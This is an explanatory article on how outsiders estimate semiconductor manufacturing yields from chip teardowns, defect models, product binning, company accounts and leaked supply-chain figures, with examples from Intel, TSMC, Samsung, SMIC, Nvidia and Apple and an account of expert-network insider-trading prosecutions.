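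Finally, foundries can wait for good news before publishing. If a company publishes a comparison only when its new process is ahead, its charts will show steady progress even if half of its processes disappoint. Intel's silence about Intel 4 and Intel 3 might be a sign of trouble on those nodes, but companies can have other reasons for staying silent. For example, by April 2026 TSMC was already selling N2 chips and had far more demand than it could meet, so it had little to gain from publishing another defect curve, even a good one.

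## What can a chip on sale reveal about yield?

Anyone can buy a chip and cut it open, so a foundry can't hide the size of a die or the process used to make it for long. Yield is harder to determine, because every chip on sale has passed its tests. A laboratory that opens 1,000 phones will find 1,000 working processors whether the yield was 20% or 90%. So outsiders also study the range of versions a company sells, since some of the cheaper ones contain dies that partly failed.

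### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

Torrance and James's *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* describes the work of Chipworks, a Canadian company that analysed chips for manufacturers and patent lawyers. US law allows people to take chips apart to teach, analyse or evaluate their design, and Japan and the European Union have similar rules.

When Samsung released the Galaxy Watch 7, engineers at TechInsights removed the processor from the circuit board, read its markings and recorded the die size, according to the company's *Samsung Exynos W1000 Processor*. To reach a die inside a plastic package, a lab usually dissolves the plastic in acid that leaves the silicon intact. In a review of 187 research papers, *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) found that some packages have a cover that comes off mechanically, and that a metal lid over several dies may need milling. The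 lab then photographs and measures the bare die.

To learn how a chip was made, engineers cut through all the layers of a die, which destroys it, and look at the cut edge under an electron microscope, because a photograph from above shows little about the manufacturing process. They measure the distances between transistors and between wires, and the thickness and material of each layer. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues explain in *CRESS* (2026) that a lab with a database of known processes can then look for a match. Recovering the whole circuit takes far more work, because the lab has to strip the die one layer at a time and take up to 1,000 photographs of each layer, which software stitches together.

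A cross-section of a chip can help identify the process used to make it. The Chinese foundry SMIC had published no roadmap for its newest processes, and observers disagreed over whether Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved version of SMIC's existing N+2. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* used the company's measurements to identify a new process, N+3. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from a second lab, agrees and reports that the chip's standard cells, the small building blocks of its logic, are 228 nm tall, compared with 252 nm on N+2.

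Such measurements come from a few tiny samples. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their smallest dimensions are approximate, and one cut they had aimed at the graphics processor landed on the memory next to it. Closely related processes can also be hard to tell apart. TSMC's N6, for example, packs in more transistors than N7 without directly shrinking the spacing between them.

### What follows from the die area

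With the die area, an outsider can estimate the gross dies per wafer, which is the number of complete dies that fit on a wafer before any of them fail. AnySilicon gives a common formula:

Gross dies = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². On a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 505 and the second is 56, which leaves 449 dies.

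The real number is probably a little lower. If the fab leaves 0.1 mm between dies for the saw and can't use the outermost 3 mm of the wafer, the formula gives 422. The formula is also less reliable for large dies, because a larger share of them overlap the rim. For the 814 mm² die of Nvidia's H100, it gives 63, while Cerebras counts 72. In *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, De Vries (2005) compared several formulas with exact counts and calculated coefficients that make them more accurate. De Vries also found that the best way to account for a die's shape was to use the average of its width and height.

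The number of gross dies per wafer is much more useful if the outsider also knows how many wafers the fab processed. Suppose SMIC made 1,000 wafers with 422 Kirin dies each, and Huawei sold 250,000 phones containing them. The yield must have been at least 59%, and could have been higher because some good chips might still be in a warehouse. Without the wafer count, the outsider couldn't tell whether the chips came from a few wafers with high yield or many with low yield.

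Software can hide this gap. TechInsights' die calculator gives gross dies, yield and working dies per wafer, but the user has to enter the defect density, among other numbers, so the yield is only as accurate as the user's guess.

The photographs also show which parts of the chip have spares. An outsider can count the identical cores on the die and compare the total with the number the company advertises. In a memory block, a closer look at the layers may reveal spare rows. If a block needs 1,024 rows to hold its stated capacity and has 1,032, eight are spare. Ahmad and Wagner counted 24 arrays of 128 KiB in each bank of the Kirin's largest shared cache, which add up to exactly the 3 MiB they give for the bank. The cache therefore seems to have no whole spare arrays, though each array may have spare rows. Spares show how many failures the designers prepared for, which the designers had to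 decide before the fab made the first wafer.

Engineers can also judge how hard a process is to run. To print the finest wires on N+3, SMIC has to pattern a single layer in several steps, and each extra step adds chances for error. The TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*, wrote that the process "is expected to face significant yield challenges" for this reason. That is a reasonable expectation, but the wires in a working chip would look the same whether the fab had solved the problem or was throwing away most of its dies.

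### Which versions are on sale?

Companies often sell one die in several versions, or SKUs, with different numbers of working cores. Outsiders may be able to infer something about yield from how many cores are disabled in the best version, how long a version with every core takes to appear, how far apart the prices are, and which versions are in stock. If fully working dies are rare, a company would probably launch with cut-down versions, charge a lot for the best one, and often run out of it.

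Each of these signs has other explanations. A company may delay its best version so that it has something new to sell next year. It may charge a high price because a few customers will pay it. It can also release a full version while yields are still very low, if it needs only a few. If just 1% of dies were flawless, 10,000 wafers with 422 dies each would still supply about 42,000 of them.

Which part of a chip is disabled can reveal more about yield than the number of disabled cores. A company has little reason to give up a feature most of its customers want, so it looked like a sign of poor yield when Intel sold its first 10nm processor with the graphics switched off.

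### Estimating defects from a 16-core chip

A hypothetical 200 mm² die has 16 identical cores of 10 mm² each. The other 40 mm² holds shared circuits without spares, so a defect there ruins the die. Its maker sells dies with 16, 15 or 14 working cores and throws away the rest.

Under the Poisson model, each core works with probability p = exp(−a·D0), where a is the area of one core, 0.1 cm². The share of dies with exactly k faulty cores and working shared circuits is:

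C(16, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(16−k) × exp(−0.4·D0)

C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k cores out of 16, which is 1 for no cores, 16 for one and 120 for two. The last factor is the probability that the 0.4 cm² of shared circuits has no defect.

| | D0 = 0.1 per cm² | D0 = 0.5 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty cores | 82% | 37% |
| One faulty core | 13% | 30% |
| Two faulty cores | 1% | 12% |
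| Thrown away | 4% | 21% |
| Mix on sale (16, 15 and 14 cores) | 85%, 14%, 1% | 47%, 38%, 15% |

An outsider sees only the last row but can easily tell the two mixes apart. For every 100 sixteen-core chips, the company has 16 fifteen-core chips on the cleaner process and 82 on the dirtier one.

The outsider can also work backwards from chip counts to the defect density, D0. If R is the number of fifteen-core chips divided by the number of sixteen-core chips, then D0 = ln(1 + R/16)/a, where a is the area of one core, measured from the die photograph. With R = 0.82 and a = 0.1 cm², this gives 0.5 defects per cm². Defects in the shared circuits don't affect R because they remove a die from sale however many of its cores work.

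For the same reason, the method misses any problem that ruins whole dies. Suppose two misaligned layers ruin 30% of the dies on every wafer. The surviving dies would have the same mix of faulty cores as before, so the outsider would still calculate 0.5, even though the share of dies good enough to sell on the dirtier process would have fallen from 79% to 55%.

The method also needs the number of chips sold in each version, which companies rarely publish. An outsider might use retailers' stock or sales rankings, but those mostly miss chips that are sold directly to computer makers.

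### When companies switch off good cores

The calculation assumes that every missing core is faulty, but a company can also switch off a working core to make a cheaper version. Of 1,000 dies from the cleaner process, about 819 are flawless. If customers want the mix that the dirtier process would have produced, the company can supply it by downgrading about 370 of the flawless dies. The outsider would then estimate 0.5 defects per cm², five times the real figure.

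Nvidia's GB202 graphics chip suggests that companies do this on a large scale. The die measures 750 mm² and has 192 cores, but the best version that Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* lists has 188, and the RTX 5090 has 170. At 0.1 defects per cm², the density that Cerebras reports for TSMC's 5nm process, a GB202 die would have 0.75 defects on average, and 47% of dies would have none. Nvidia would then have many dies with all 192 cores working, but would not be selling a 192-core version.

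The RTX 5090 has 22 cores switched off. It also has only three-quarters of the best version's cache and three of each type of video block instead of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*. Even at ten times the defect density, the average die would have 7.5 defects, too few to explain all of this. Some of the disabled cores may work but run too slowly or use too much power. The main reason, though, is that Nvidia has to make every RTX 5090 the same, so if a die has three faulty cores, Nvidia has to switch off 19 good ones as well.

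Cerebras's own processor, which takes up most of a wafer, is an even clearer example. It has 970,000 cores, of which the product uses 900,000. The company estimates that the chip would have about 46 defects. Someone who counted the 70,000 inactive cores as faulty would overestimate the damage by a factor of about 1,500.

Companies can also make yields look better than they are by keeping faulty dies off the market. Apple's iPhone 16 Pro models used the A18 Pro, made on TSMC's N3E process, with all six graphics cores working. An outsider could not tell from those phones that Apple was also collecting chips with a faulty core. In March 2026, Apple began taking orders for the MacBook Neo, a $599 laptop that uses the A18 Pro with five graphics cores. MacRumors' *Apple is Reportedly Facing a 'Massive Dilemma' With the MacBook Neo* (2026) cites the columnist Tim Culpan as saying that Apple had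 planned to build five to six million of them before stopping production of that model.

To calculate a yield from those leftovers, an outsider would need to know how many A18 Pro dies TSMC had made in total. Five million would be 10% of 50 million chips but only about 3% of 150 million. The leftovers also built up over a long period, so they would at best give an average yield for the whole production run.

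The laptop then sold better than Apple expected. Culpan reported in April that the leftover chips would run out, and in May that Apple now planned about 10 million laptops and that TSMC would make more A18 Pros, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple kicks off new run of A18 Pro chips* (2026). MacRumors points out that Apple would have to switch off a graphics core on the new chips to match the old ones. The disabled core could therefore be faulty in one laptop and working in another laptop of the same model. The shortage of five-core chips came from strong demand, so it was not evidence that TSMC's yield had changed.

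An outsider could try to tell whether a company is disabling defective cores or good ones by buying many chips and checking which core is off. Random defects should hit identical cores about equally often, so the disabled core should vary from chip to chip. If it is always the same one, the company is probably switching off good cores. A varied pattern is weaker evidence, because the company might be switching off the slowest good core on each chip.

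Changes in the SKU mix over time may also help show whether a company downgrades good dies. If it never does, the cheaper versions should become scarce relative to the best one as yields improve. If they stay plentiful for years, the company is probably downgrading good dies, and the SKU mix mainly reflects what customers want to buy.

### Samsung's 3nm chips

Samsung's 3nm process was the first on the market with gate-all-around transistors, but for about a year outsiders had little proof of what Samsung was making with it. No chip designer had confirmed using the first version, SF3E, according to *Samsung's First 3nm GAA Chip Found in Cryptominer* (Shilov). Then TechInsights found an SF3E chip in the Whatsminer M56S++, a cryptocurrency-mining machine from the Chinese company MicroBT, as Lin reported for DIGITIMES Asia in July 2023. *Samsung's Groundbreaking 3nm GAA Process*, by TechInsights,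 mentions more than 280 electron-microscope images of the chip.

The discovery proved that Samsung could make working gate-all-around chips and that a customer had put them in a commercial product, but it didn't show how many dies Samsung had thrown away to make them. TechInsights' *MicroBT KF1978E ASIC Miner Samsung SF3E GAA Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* calls this the first gate-all-around technology in high-volume manufacturing, but a chip's structure can't show its production volume either. Samsung claimed "stable yields", which could describe a consistently low yield.

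A mining chip is also an easy first product. Shilov explains that such chips tend to be small, with simple, repetitive logic and very little memory. If a process has 2 defects per cm², the Poisson model gives a yield of 67% for a 20 mm² mining chip and 14% for a 100 mm² phone processor. About 3,400 of these mining chips fit on a wafer, so even a 20% yield would give the customer nearly 700 working chips per wafer.

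A year later, TechInsights examined the Exynos W1000 from the Galaxy Watch 7. The cross-section showed nanosheets, the thin stacked channels of a gate-all-around transistor, and TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) in Exynos W1000 Processor Confirmed* identified the process as SF3, Samsung's second 3nm version. This was stronger evidence of progress than the mining chip, because the watch chip is much more complex, with five processor cores and a graphics unit. But TechInsights noted that a smartwatch sells in lower volumes than a phone, and left open whether Samsung could make SF3 good enough for its next flagship phone. TechInsights gave no yield for either chip. The percentages the press reported for Samsung's 3nm processes came from other kinds of sources.

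## What do earnings, margins and write-downs reveal?

Companies that keep their yields secret still have to publish accounts. Yield affects many of the numbers in them, because a low yield makes each good chip more expensive and reduces someone's profit. An outsider can in principle work backwards from profit to yield, but this is difficult because companies mostly report costs for whole businesses, and those costs also depend on demand, prices and the age of the equipment.

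### How a bad die reaches the accounts

For a single product, the link between yield and cost is simple:

Cost per good die = wafer cost / (gross dies × yield)

Suppose a company spends $9,000 to process a wafer with 450 dies. It then spends $10 to package and test each good die and sells each finished chip for $60. The table shows its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after production costs.

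| Yield | Cost per good die | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $22 | 46% |
| 80% | $25 | 42% |
| 60% | $33 | 28% |
| 40% | $50 | 0% |
| 30% | $67 | −28% |

Raising the yield from 30% to 40% saves $17 per die, while raising it from 80% to 90% saves less than $3. Accounts are therefore most useful for spotting very bad yields. Going from a good yield to an excellent one adds less than five points of margin here, which an ordinary price change could hide.

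A company records a chip's cost as inventory, an asset, until it sells the chip. The cost then moves into cost of sales, where it reduces profit. A bad month in the fab may therefore lower profits a quarter or two later.

Chips that cost too much are an exception. Accounting rules don't let a company value inventory at more than its expected selling price minus the cost of finishing it. In the example, a die is worth at most $50 because the chip sells for $60 and still needs $10 of packaging and testing. At a 30% yield, the company has to write each $67 die down to $50 and record the $17 loss immediately. At 60%, each die costs $33, so the company has nothing to write down. But if the chip's price then drops to $40, each die is worth only $30, and the company has to take a write-down although its yield hasn't changed.

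Poor yield can also add to the start-up costs of staffing a new production line and running test wafers before the company has much to sell. In the worst case, poor yield leads to an impairment, which weak demand can also cause. The company decides that its equipment will never earn back its recorded value and cuts that value in one step.

When a foundry charges by the wafer, its customer bears the cost of a low yield, so an outsider has to look for that cost in the customer's accounts. Intel designs most of the chips it makes, so it bears the cost itself. It has also disclosed more about the cost of its 18A process than foundries usually do.

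### Intel halves the cost of a laptop chip

On Intel's October 2025 earnings call, David Zinsner, the chief financial officer, said that 18A yields were adequate for supply but not yet for the margins Intel needed. A company can make up for bad dies by processing more wafers, as long as it is willing to pay for them.

Intel reportedly ramps up production at yields of 50% or more and makes a profit from around 70% to 80%, so the statement suggests that 18A's yield was somewhere in between. But Intel badly needed the new process and may have started ramping up earlier than usual. In January 2026 Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, said that yields matched Intel's internal plans but were "still below where I want them to be" (Tan and Zinsner, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*).

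In Tan and Zinsner's July 2026 *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Zinsner said that Intel's foundry had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake SKU by roughly 50% since the start of the year. Panther Lake is a laptop processor whose main tile, or die, Intel makes on 18A.

Rearranging the cost equation gives the change in yield:

New yield / old yield = (new wafer cost / old wafer cost) × (old cost per good die / new cost per good die)

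If the wafer cost stayed the same, halving the cost per die means the yield doubled. It could have gone from 35% to 70%, or from 45% to 90%, but it can't have been above 50% in January.

The wafer cost almost certainly fell, though. Zinsner attributed lower wafer costs to higher yields, faster production and larger scale. A fab has large fixed costs, especially depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its working life. If fixed costs made up 60% of the cost of a wafer in January and Intel then doubled the number of wafers, each wafer would cost 30% less. The yield would then have needed to rise by a factor of only 1.4, for example from 50% to 70%. The number of wafers could plausibly have doubled, because Zinsner said that 18A output grew by more than 50% in the second quarter alone, although some of that growth may have come from better yield if he was counting chips.

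The yield might also have more than doubled. Panther Lake combines several tiles in one package, and TSMC makes some of them, so if Intel's figure covers the whole product, part of the cost is unrelated to 18A. Suppose the 18A tile made up $70 of every $100 of cost in January, and the other $30 didn't change. To cut the total to $50, Intel would have had to cut the tile's cost from $70 to $20. At a constant wafer cost, that would take 3.5 times the yield.

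The table shows how many times higher the yield would have to be under different assumptions, if only the cost of the 18A tile changed.

| 18A tile's share of the January cost | Wafer cost unchanged | Wafer cost down 30% | Wafer cost down 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Cheaper packaging or cheaper tiles from TSMC would lower these ratios, so the 50% figure doesn't set a firm minimum or maximum for the improvement, though some combinations are unlikely. A ratio of 3.5 requires a January yield below 29%, which is hard to reconcile with Zinsner's view in October that the yield was adequate for supply. If the January yield was above 50%, the yield can't have doubled, and cheaper wafers or other savings must account for part of the reduction. Most likely, the yield rose substantially and wafers also got cheaper. The remark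 can't confirm any of the percentages analysts have published for 18A.

Zinsner also expected "an additional 20 percent" reduction by the end of the year. He could have meant 20% of the January cost, which would leave 30% of it, or 20% of the remaining cost, which would leave 40%.

The next update came with the third-quarter results in October 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, put the reduction in 18A costs at 40%. The earlier 50% referred to one version of one product, so the lower figure doesn't mean that costs had risen since July. Hsiao also notes that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

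On the same earnings call, Tan said that 18A's yield had improved by double digits (권, 2026, *인텔 "서버 CPU 수요 급증에 생산능력 확대 주력*), which could mean percentage points or percent. Starting from 60%, a gain of ten percentage points would bring the yield to 70% and make each good die 14% cheaper, while a gain of ten percent would bring it to 66% and make each good die 9% cheaper.

### What Intel's foundry losses show

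Intel reports the results of its foundry business separately, and the losses shrank as 18A ramped up.

| Quarter | Foundry revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 56% |
| Q1 2026 | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 44% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | 36% |
| Q3 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | 28% |

Rising yields would produce this pattern, but so would fuller use of the fab's capacity. Adding the loss to the revenue gives the foundry's total costs, which rose from $7.0 billion to $8.6 billion. Revenue grew about 49% over the period, while costs grew only 23%. A business with high fixed costs could see that without any change in yield.

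The loss also depends on prices that Intel sets for itself. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $293 million, or about 5%, of the foundry's revenue, and Intel's own product groups provided nearly all the rest. In January Zinsner expected foundry revenue to grow partly because of "Intel 18A pricing". If Intel raises the price its product groups pay for a wafer, the foundry's loss shrinks and the product groups' profit falls by the same amount, with no change in yield.

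Research spending can hide yield gains in a foundry's operating loss. In Tan and Zinsner's April 2026 *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Zinsner said that better yields on Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A had raised the foundry's gross margin in the first quarter. But Intel also spent more on developing 14A, so the operating loss shrank by only $72 million. In the second quarter it shrank by $348 million, which Zinsner attributed to yields, faster production and scale. Using the loss to measure yield would therefore suggest that 18A improved nearly five times as much in the second quarter as in the first.

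### Why the company's gross margin is a poor guide

Intel's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 shows that gross margin can fall even when a company reports better yields. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports a gross margin of 43.0% for the third quarter and forecasts 37.1% for the fourth, both under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules. At the midpoint of the forecast, revenue would fall by about $1 billion and cost of sales would rise by about $0.3 billion. On the same earnings call, Tan reported better yields for both Intel 3 and 18A, though an outsider looking only at the margin might have suspected a problem in the fabs.

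Factors other than yield may also have hurt Intel's results. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that high memory prices had reduced demand for PCs, and that Intel expected its client sales to fall by 20% from one quarter to the next. When a fab makes fewer chips, each one carries a larger share of the fixed costs. An explosion had also killed two workers and shut an Intel plant in Israel. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Intel shares plummet more than 20% following weak guidance* that Zinsner expected the shutdown to cost about $600 million in revenue over two quarters.

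Intel also planned to take Panther Lake capacity offline to build more Granite Rapids data centre processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms Nova Lake will use advanced 18A-P node*. Anyone who used Panther Lake shipments to judge how well 18A was working could have mistaken the effect of this decision for a yield problem.

A company can also earn high profits while its yields are too low. In the third quarter, Intel's data centre revenue was 78% higher than a year earlier. Martin reports that Tan named the yield and production time of Intel 3, the process used to make Intel's Xeon 6 server processors, as one of three things limiting supply, along with the explosion and an industry-wide shortage of packaging material. The business did very well anyway because demand for server chips was so strong.

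Old inventory can distort margins too. Intel forecast a gross margin of about 34.5% for the first quarter of 2026, excluding certain items such as stock compensation, and achieved 41%. Zinsner attributed the extra 6.5 points to higher volume, product mix and higher prices, and that volume included chips Intel had already written down. Better 18A yields offset only some of the extra cost of the new process. In the earlier example, a chip made at a 60% yield earns a gross margin of 28%. If the company had already written the die down to zero, the same chip would earn 83%, because the only cost left to record would be the $10 for packaging and testing.

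During a shortage, a company can also sell slow or partly defective dies that it would normally throw away. It has already paid for the wafer, so most of the extra revenue is profit, even though the fab has no fewer defects than before.

### Why a successful new process can lower margins

A company's gross margin can fall because a new process is improving. Suppose a company earns a 45% margin on its older chips and 10% on chips from its new process, which make up 5% of revenue. Its overall margin is about 43%. A year later, better yields have raised the new chips' margin to 25%, and the company sells many more of them, so they make up 20% of revenue. The overall margin is now 41%, about two points lower, even though the new chips are more profitable. In April 2026, Zinsner gave a similar reason for expecting a lower margin in the second quarter, when 18A would make up a larger part of sales.

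TSMC's investors are used to this effect, which they call margin dilution. Wendell Huang, the company's chief financial officer, told them in January 2026 that the 2nm ramp would reduce TSMC's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points over the year. The formula is:

Dilution = new process's share of revenue × (margin on everything else − margin on the new process)

If 2nm chips make up 10% of revenue and dilute TSMC's overall margin by 2.5 points, their margin is 25 points lower than the margin on everything else. Converting those 25 points into a yield would be a mistake, because TSMC usually sells whole wafers, so dead dies cost its customers more than they cost TSMC. The margin on a new process is low mainly because the equipment is new and depreciation starts before the fab is full. TSMC also has to agree prices with customers before it knows all its costs.

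The margin on the 3nm process supports this view. Huang expected it to reach the company average only during 2026, although volume production had begun at the end of 2022. Yield problems are unlikely to have lasted that long on a process that TSMC was selling in huge quantities. Huang also expected TSMC's new fabs abroad to dilute the company's margin by 2 to 3 points at first and 3 to 4 points later, because they cost more to run than fabs in Taiwan.

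Margin dilution might be stronger evidence of yield when the foundry sells good dies at a fixed price, as TSMC reportedly did for Apple's first 3nm chips. Even then, an outsider would need to know the price, the wafer cost and how much of the revenue came from that deal.

### What write-downs and impairments show

Companies take write-downs for many reasons, so write-downs are less direct evidence of failure than they appear. Intel's largest recent case was in the third quarter of 2024, when it lost $16.6 billion, its biggest quarterly loss ever. Stocktwits' *Intel Stock Rises Pre-Market On Better-Than-Feared Q3* attributes the loss to restructuring charges and write-downs, but the comparison in Intel (2025) shows that it also included $7.9 billion of tax expense. Neither the tax expense nor the $5.6 billion of restructuring and other charges affected the gross margin, because companies record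 both after gross profit.

One charge that did affect gross margin that quarter was about $3.1 billion for impairments and faster depreciation of Intel's manufacturing equipment, nearly all of it recorded in cost of sales. Most of the equipment was for Intel 7, a process that had been in volume production for years. Intel took the charge after comparing its capacity with the demand it expected, so the problem was too many machines, and the yield on Intel 7 may have been good.

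Intel reported a gross margin of 15.0% for the quarter and 38.2% for the same quarter a year later. Without the $3.1 billion charge, the first figure would have been about 38%. Almost all of the 23-point recovery therefore came from the absence of the charge rather than from better manufacturing.

Smaller inventory charges are also hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, such charges caused the operating profit of Intel's client group to fall by about $173 million from the previous quarter. Zinsner said Intel took them to match its factory network to demand for client and server chips. Without his explanation, an outsider could reasonably have blamed 18A, since the client group was selling more and more chips made on it.

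An impairment can be indirect evidence of yield trouble if a company abandons a process before selling much of its output. Low yield is still hard to distinguish from a lack of customers, because customers tend to avoid a foundry with low yields. Managers also choose when to review the value of equipment, so the charge may come long after engineers knew about the problem.

### Samsung's foundry losses

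Samsung's accounts are even less helpful because the company reports only one profit figure for its whole chip division, which includes the foundry, memory and System LSI, the unit that designs its phone processors. To estimate the foundry's loss, analysts first estimate memory's profit and subtract it from the division's. They then have to split the remainder between the foundry and System LSI.

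A small error in estimating memory's profit becomes a large one in the result. In the second quarter of 2025, the chip division earned an operating profit of 0.4 trillion won. If memory earned 3 trillion won, the other two businesses lost 2.6 trillion, but if it earned 2 trillion, they lost 1.6 trillion. Brokers commonly estimated the two businesses' combined loss at around 2 trillion won a quarter for the first half of that year, but press reports often describe such figures as "foundry losses".

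Even an exact figure for the foundry's results wouldn't reveal its yield. Samsung attributed the foundry's weak results that quarter to low use of its older production lines and to inventory write-downs caused by US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. A die that Samsung isn't allowed to ship loses its value even if it passed every test. Older processes usually have good yields, so an underused line can lose a lot of money without producing many bad chips.

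The estimated losses are still useful for checking a claim of success. If Samsung says that its newest process has become profitable and analysts still estimate a large loss, they can reasonably ask where the money is going. But a low yield on 3nm is only one possible answer. The estimated loss and a rumoured yield also can't be treated as independent evidence, because an analyst who heard the rumour may have used it to estimate the loss.

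### Which signals are worth using

A few accounting signals show whether yield is rising or falling. Almost none show by how much.

| Signal | Direction of yield | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of one named product | Probably rising, especially if the company credits yield | A rough estimate, if the outsider knows how the wafer cost and other parts changed |
| Smaller foundry loss | Only if the company names yield as a cause | No |
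| Company-wide gross margin | No | No |
| Margin dilution from a new process | No, in most cases | No |
| Inventory write-down | Possibly falling, if the company blames production costs | No |
| Impairment of equipment | Rarely | No |

Outsiders depend heavily on the company's explanation, so its motives matter. Managers like to credit their own work when results improve. Intel (2026) attributed higher volume in the second quarter to better yields and faster production. Both probably helped, but Intel gave no breakdown that would let an investor check how much. Explanations that embarrass the company are more believable. AMD cited its foundry's yields when it cut a forecast in 2011, and Tan admitted in October 2026 that Intel 3's yield was holding back sales of Intel's most profitable chips. Neither company had much reason to invent a manufacturing problem, so an outsider can learn more from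 such an admission than from a change of several points in gross margin.

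## Where do leaked yield figures and supply-chain checks come from?

Many yield percentages in the news start with unnamed people in the chip supply chain, who mention a number to a reporter or analyst. The reporter or analyst publishes it, a social media account summarises the article, and technology sites rewrite the summary. In early 2025, for example, Taiwan's Economic Daily News published figures for how many 2nm wafers TSMC could make. An account called Jukanlosreve posted them, a technology site turned the post into an article, and the industry site Design & Reuse carried that article, four steps away from whoever supplied the numbers.

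### Who can see what

| Source | What they can see | Why they might slant it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry engineer | Test results for the products they work on | Pride in their own project, or a grudge against the company |
| Foundry sales staff | Orders and shipments | Want customers to think the process is ready |
| Customer | Test results for its own dies | Wants a lower price, or someone to blame for a late product |
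| Equipment or materials supplier | Orders for machines and chemicals | Gains if investors expect the fab to expand |
| Packaging or test firm | How many good dies arrive, and sometimes the wafer map | Depends on the foundry or its customers for work |
| Rival foundry | What shared customers and suppliers say | Gains if customers lose confidence |

Suppliers rarely see test results, so their yield figures are usually inferences. For example, a fab that orders more chemicals than expected may have new customers, or it may be processing extra wafers to make up for bad dies.

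The people who know most about a foundry's yields also take the greatest risk by talking. In August 2025 TSMC fired two employees it suspected of stealing secrets of its 2nm process. Police arrested them and a third suspect in the first trade-secrets case under Taiwan's National Security Act, according to The Record's *Taiwan's TSMC fires engineers over suspected theft of semiconductor secrets*. Goodmans' *Fallout from Trade Secret Theft in Taiwan* describes the alleged aim as helping the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron become a supplier to TSMC. An engineer thinking of giving a yield figure to a reporter would probably have noticed the case, even though it wasn't about yields. The "industry sources" cited for yield figures may therefore often be people who heard them from someone else.

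### How analysts make checks, and what the law forbids

Brokers, which trade shares for investors and sell them research, make supply-chain checks by asking many people indirect questions. An analyst might ask a chip designer whether its chips are arriving on time, a packaging firm whether it has idle machines, and an equipment maker whether the fab has postponed an order. If all three describe delays, the analyst may suspect low yield and use a cost model to estimate the yield. The published percentage may be the analyst's own calculation, even if readers take it for a leak.

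Analysts also pay companies called expert networks to introduce them to industry insiders. This is legal in the United States, but the law forbids trading on material nonpublic information that someone obtained by breaking a duty to keep it secret, according to a press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2011). Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. A yield can easily meet that test, since AMD once had to cut a forecast because of its foundry's yields.

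The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) protects analysts who assemble harmless details into a "mosaic" that reveals something important. It also introduced Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving material information to selected investors before the public. The rule doesn't cover what companies tell journalists, and it exempts foreign companies such as TSMC. A foundry can therefore give a newspaper a flattering yield figure without breaking Regulation FD.

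The same document mentions reports that companies had shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. An analyst who depends on a foundry's goodwill has a reason to favor high estimates of its yields, while one whose clients have bet against the foundry's shares has a reason to favor low ones.

### The expert-network prosecutions

In December 2010 US prosecutors charged an executive of the expert network Primary Global Research (PGR) and three of its consultants, including Manosha Karunatilaka, an account manager at TSMC's office in Burlington, Massachusetts. SEC Actions' *This Week in Securities Litigation* (2010) lists the criminal case as *U.S. v. Shimoon*. *Insider trading case focuses on Apple's secrets* (Hays, 2010) reports that a former hedge fund manager told investigators that staff at his fund would call a PGR consultant shortly before the consultant's employer published earnings.

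Karunatilaka pleaded guilty in May 2011. According to the prosecutors' statement in Evertiq's *Former TSMC manager pled guilty on insider trading charges* (2011), he admitted that his information had produced trading gains of more than $1 million, and PGR paid him over $35,000 between January 2008 and June 2010. The statement mentions product sales and shipping information but not yields. Courthouse News reported that he told the judge he received $200 per conversation and that TSMC didn't know about the payments. At that rate, he had about 175 conversations, or nearly six a month. He received an 18-month prison sentence, according to Courthouse News' *Inside Trader Sentenced to 18 Months*.

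PGR's website said that its consultants could not disclose confidential information. But according to a civil complaint that the SEC filed in February 2011 against six other people connected with PGR, an employee named Bob Nguyen looked for insiders willing to do so, and assured them that nobody would record their calls or publish their last names. Nguyen had already pleaded guilty in a criminal case and admitted that one of PGR's goals was to recruit employees of public companies who would reveal such information (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Expert Networking Firm Employee Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court*, 2011).

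The complaint also shows how one insider can look like several before anything reaches the press. Walter Shimoon, who worked for the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, allegedly spoke to at least eleven hedge funds in about a year. Nguyen put summaries of Shimoon's remarks on a website for other clients. Analysts at different funds could each have believed they had their own source, and if they had compared notes, they could have mistaken one man's remarks for independent confirmation.

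Some of the alleged tips were very accurate. In May 2008 a consultant told clients that the chip designer Marvell would report quarterly revenue of $804 million and a gross margin of 51.6%. Days later Marvell reported $804 million and 52%, so clients could see that the source was good. Clients can't check a seller of yield figures this way, because the foundry doesn't publish its yields.

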